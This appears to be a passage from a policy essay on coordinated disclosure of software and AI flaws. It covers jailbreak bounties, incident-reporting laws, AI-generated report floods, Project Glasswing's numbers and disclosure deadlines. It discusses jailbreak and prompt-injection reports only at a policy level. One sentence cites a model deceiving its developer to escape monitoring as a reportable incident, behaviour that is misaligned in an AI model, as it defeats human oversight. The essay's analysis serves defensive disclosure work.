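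Other agreements between developers carry more legal risk than exchanging jailbreaks. Developers who agreed to cap payments for a universal jailbreak at $20,000 in their separate bounties would be fixing the price of researchers' work. A pooled prize for flaws that affect all members is easier to defend because it pays for something no member would buy alone. Members should still be free to pay more in their own bounties, and they should not use the programme to agree on release dates or exclude a rival. An independent organiser can lower the risk by keeping each member's commercial information from the others.

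### What developers must report

Several laws in California and the EU now require companies to report incidents. The rules most relevant to AI developers are:

| Law | What must be reported | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
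| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | First warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72 | The national computer security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
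| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 33 | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The data protection authority |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for critical safety incidents, and a universal jailbreak that a researcher has found but nobody has misused does not meet it. These incidents include theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A case where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Members of the public can report incidents too.

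The AI Act similarly defines serious incidents as events that have led to harm, such as a death, major damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, is five days.

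The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering flaws themselves. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 to makers of software sold in the EU. That software would include an AI company's desktop or phone app, but generally not a service that runs only on a website. But a maker has to report a vulnerability only when it has reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the vulnerability.

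None of these laws would have required xAI to tell a regulator about Barton-Cooper's jailbreak when it arrived, or any developer to warn a competitor. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require software makers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, and report flaws in components to their maintainers. These duties should cover a prompt injection that lets an outsider take files through an AI company's desktop app. Whether they also cover a jailbreak will depend on how regulators interpret the Act's definition of a vulnerability.

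## When reports arrive faster than they can be checked and fixed

Someone has to check every report that a bounty, shared programme or coordinator receives. When more reports arrive each week than reviewers can clear, the backlog grows by the difference. A new report's wait in weeks is roughly the backlog divided by the number of reports cleared each week. Writing a convincing report used to take skill and time, which kept the number of reports low. A language model can now write one in minutes, whether or not the vulnerability is real.

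### What a flood of cheap reports costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme receives 100 reports a week, of which 20 are valid. Its reviewers can check 120 a week, so there is no backlog. Each check costs $200 of their time, so the programme spends $1,000 on checking for every valid report, before paying any reward. Then an influx of AI-written reports doubles the volume to 200 a week, but still only 20 are valid. Checking them all would cost $2,000 per valid report.

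The checking cost per valid report equals the cost of one check divided by the share of reports that are valid. If each check cost $200 and only 2% of reports were valid, the programme would spend $10,000 on checking for each valid report.

The reviewers can still check only 120 reports a week, so the backlog grows by 80. If they take reports in order, they find about 12 valid ones a week and leave the other eight in the pile. After ten weeks the backlog is 800, and a new report waits nearly seven weeks. A finder who had agreed to a 45-day embargo could publish before anyone at the company had read the report. Hiring two-thirds more reviewers would stop the backlog from growing, but the senders could easily double their volume again.

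### GitHub and Google restrict their bounties

In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public program and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, 2026). A private program lets a company keep reports from people it trusts out of the general queue.

Google went further on 1 October, when it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty it had run since 2022 for its open-source software, such as the programming language Go. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google's reason, a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google still handles reports sent before that date, and some flaws that affect its cloud products qualify for another bounty. It promised an update in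 early 2027.

If "vast majority" means that 95% of reports are invalid, and each report costs $200 in staff time to check, a program spends $4,000 on checking for each valid report. Chrome's bounty once paid about $1,160 per reward, so checking reports could easily cost more than the rewards. But a freeze also turns away the valid 5%, and some of the people who found those vulnerabilities may publish them.

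### Valid reports without anyone to fix them

Every report takes up reviewers' time, and a valid one also takes up the time of whoever writes the fix. Better checking can't relieve a shortage of programmers' time. If the reviewers in the example caught up and confirmed 20 vulnerabilities a week, but the programmers could fix only 15, the repair backlog would grow by five a week. Linux kernel maintainers said that most of the extra reports they received were correct, and HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty because vulnerabilities were being found faster than they could be fixed. Most of the reports Google received, by contrast, were wrong.

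Project Glasswing, a shared programme for finding flaws in software in general, not in AI models, has produced valid reports on a much larger scale. Anthropic started it in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release publicly because the safeguards against misuse for hacking were not strong enough. Quartz (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco, JPMorgan and Amazon's cloud business among the partners. The partners search their own software, and Anthropic scans open-source projects. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

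Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's later total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, plus 5,500 from its open-source scans by October. Over 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey. That estimate may be too high, since partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer.

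Nobody outside knows how many of these the partners have fixed. As Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026), outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly. For the open-source part, Anthropic publishes a dashboard, which showed these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
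| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review, so the rows don't form a simple sequence. That left about 28,000 candidates with neither an outside review nor a report. Reviewers at six security firms reproduce each bug, judge its severity and write a report, and Anthropic says this human work limits the pace. Patching is slow too, since maintainers had patched only 12% of the vulnerabilities reported to them.

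Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. At that point they had patched 75 of 530 serious vulnerabilities. Meanwhile, companies using another Anthropic tool on their own code had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is mostly because a company can fix its own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

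### How good were the Glasswing reports?

The security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, but the dashboard showed 629 fixes on the same date. Comparing either number with all 37,966 candidates is unfair to both maintainers and Anthropic, because nobody could fix a vulnerability that Anthropic hadn't reported. Cornelißen likewise found only part of the criticism justified.

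VulnCheck is more persuasive about the backlog. Between 8 September and 2 November, Claude models added 11,813 candidates, nearly twice as many as the outside firms had reviewed since the project began. The number marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that findings left waiting would reach maintainers after somebody else had reported them. Some of the jump may be due to Anthropic updating the ledger in large batches, but duplicates on that scale suggest that delay wastes work.

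The dashboard's 94.2% validity rate includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach, so a maintainer deciding what deserves attention would get a lower figure. VulnCheck found that maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low in severity and not yet judged the other nine. This result doesn't contradict the 94.2% rate, because it covers one project and no human had reviewed the reports before the maintainers received them, but it shows how much checking human reviewers had been sparing maintainers.

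Claude was more reliable at finding bugs than at rating their severity. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 vulnerabilities that Claude had rated high or critical, but agreed with that rating for only 1,094. A programme that used the model's ratings to order its reports would therefore often put less serious bugs near the front of the queue.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The ledger partly addresses this by including a cryptographic hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint that outsiders can compare with the details once Anthropic publishes them. A shared programme for AI flaws could use the same method to show what it had received without revealing a jailbreak.

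On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) said of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The same day, it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects that sign up and sends them its findings without human review. The findings don't have to wait for Anthropic's reviewers, but the maintainers who choose to take part have to check them, and maintainers were already short of time.

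### OpenAI's plan and Anthropic's deadlines

OpenAI proposed rules for serious vulnerabilities after a difficult case in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, published on 21 October, describes a two-month effort to repair two critical vulnerabilities in PHP. The security firm Calif found one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

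OpenAI's resulting plan has five stages, which Zorz sets out:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the vulnerability and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare protections, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
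5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

The responders would reconsider the timetable if there were a leak or an attack. The plan sets no fixed length for the embargo, and OpenAI asked for advice on how long it should be.

The PHP case also shows how hard such a plan is to carry out. The companies tried to keep the vulnerabilities secret until the patches came out, but *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the process broke down at the last moment. Companies rushed to patch, and many sites had gone offline as a precaution.

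Anthropic chose fixed deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced these changes on 16 November for vulnerabilities it finds in other organisations' software:

| Rule | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of high and critical vulnerabilities | After 90 days | After 30 days |
| Publication of other vulnerabilities | After 90 days | After 45 days |
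| Asking a coordinator for help if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | After 45 days | After 30 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress, and longer in exceptional cases. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, the target is seven days. The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed.

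OpenAI and Anthropic both expected AI to find many more vulnerabilities, but they drew opposite conclusions. OpenAI left timelines open in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), arguing that complex bugs might need more time and closer collaboration. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) usually requires the maker's consent to publish, with exceptions such as when the maker doesn't respond. Anthropic argues that models can now help write fixes and that when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

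Which policy is safer depends mainly on whether a deadline makes repairs faster. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of finding a bug in any month. Over three months their chance is about 49%, so releasing a patch after one month is much safer than releasing it after three. But if there is no patch after a month, publishing the bug reveals it to every attacker. The PHP repair took about two months, longer than 30 days plus the 14-day extension, so it would have needed an exception to Anthropic's rule.

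A deadline also doesn't give maintainers more hours to work. If a project can fix three vulnerabilities a week and receives 30 serious ones at once, it will fix about 13 of them in 30 days and 19 with the extension. To address this, Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. That protects maintainers, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic sends the report. If a report waits six months in Anthropic's queue, the vulnerability stays open during that time, and someone else may find it.

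Anthropic has not kept strictly to its old deadline either. It acknowledged that some serious vulnerabilities it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension was considerate, but maintainers who expect extra time have less reason to hurry.

### Checking flaws in AI models

Reports about AI models create some of the same backlogs. One person with tools like FAR.AI's could send the developer of a weakly protected model dozens of valid reports in a day, many of them variants of a few weaknesses. The developer would need a way to group them by cause before paying bounties or fixing anything.

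AI jailbreaks are often harder to check than software bugs, because a reviewer may need hundreds of attempts to reproduce a rare one. A program can make those attempts and grade the answers, but it makes mistakes. If a jailbreak works three times in 300 attempts, a grader as accurate as FAR.AI's would flag about nine answers, only two of them real successes. An expert would still have to read all nine, and few people can judge whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work.

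A flaw that works on several companies' models multiplies this work. If finders report it to each company separately, as Anthropic asks, five companies may each assign an expert to check the same technique. Each company needs to test the technique on its own models, but they don't all need to work out whether the resulting advice is dangerous.

A company that hosts its own model can install a fix for all its users without waiting for volunteers, as open-source projects often must. Large developers can also assign many people to the work. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a recent sprint in which more than 250 people found, checked and fixed vulnerabilities across the company. But more staff can't remove every limit on fixing jailbreaks. Each new filter may block some harmless requests, as happened after Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and customers will tolerate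 only so many refusals.

Anthropic's 30-day rule generally excludes reports made to the company, so it doesn't help people who find flaws in Anthropic's own models. Jailbreak methods can reasonably stay secret for longer than software bugs, but Anthropic could still promise the people who report them an answer within a fixed time.

### Which remedies favour large developers

A bounty program can discourage careless reports by charging a deposit and returning it if the report is valid. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and 1% of someone's AI-written reports are valid. Each report earns that person $10 on average, at almost no cost. With a $20 deposit, that person would lose about $10 per report on average, while a careful hunter who is right half the time would still make $490.

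Deposits are riskier for AI flaws because companies often disagree with finders about which reports are valid. If GitHub had been holding a deposit when it at first dismissed Aonan Guan's prompt injection, its mistake would have cost Guan money. Any company that keeps deposits would also profit from rejecting reports. A shared triage body would be a better holder because it has no product to defend. It could also return the deposit for any honest report, valid or not. Unpaid reporting channels shouldn't charge at all, since even $20 would put off people who expect no payment.

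Limiting how many reports each person can have open, based on their record, would control volume without charging anyone. A program might allow a newcomer one open report at a time and someone with ten valid reports five. But people could open many accounts to get around the limit, and newcomers who find several serious flaws would have to wait. Small developers may also have almost no past reports to base limits on, whereas a large developer can build up records from its own bounty. A shared body could give each finder one record that counts at every member company, which would help small developers and newcomers most.

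Invited pools of researchers keep the number of reports low from the start, at the risk of missing talented newcomers. They mostly favour large developers, because skilled people will apply to a company that offers free access and a large prize but may ignore a small company. Running a private scheme alongside a public one, as GitHub does, leaves a way in for newcomers, provided the company still has people reading the public reports.

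Automation can reduce the work of checking reports without excluding anyone. Anthropic requires a working demonstration in its public bounty and may close theoretical or false reports written by AI. For a jailbreak, a programme could require a script, run it on the model and reject the report if the jailbreak fails. If a real jailbreak works only rarely, the reporter would need to state how often it works so that the software makes enough attempts.

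The software in OpenAI's open-source project, Patch the Planet, searches for variants of known bugs, uses AI judges to reject likely mistakes and removes duplicates. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits then review every finding before a maintainer sees it, because the models still produce many false positives. Large developers can afford to build their own systems like this. Small developers would gain more from sharing one, which could also detect when two companies had received the same jailbreak.

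Paying for fixes addresses the shortage of fixes, which none of these filters can relieve. Google now directs people who find flaws in open-source software to a programme that rewards security improvements. In the first week of Patch the Planet, the engineers proposed 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Someone still has to review each fix, since AI-written patches can introduce new vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model or change its internals, so paying them for fixes works better for shared software such as SGLang. For jailbreaks, a shared body could pay finders for sets of examples that every member can use to train its filters.

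The strongest argument for sharing triage itself is that experts are scarce. Suppose five developers each employ one biologist who needs a day, on average, to check a report, and each company receives about four reports every five working days. If arrivals and checking times vary randomly, the average wait before checking starts is four days under a standard queueing model. If the five biologists share one queue, the average wait falls to about half a day, because anyone who is free can take the next report. The companies would have to let one another's experts, or independent ones, see the jailbreaks reported to them, and a large developer with ten biologists has little reason to accept that. If the five companies together receive more reports than their biologists can check, sharing the queue will only spread the growing delay evenly among them.
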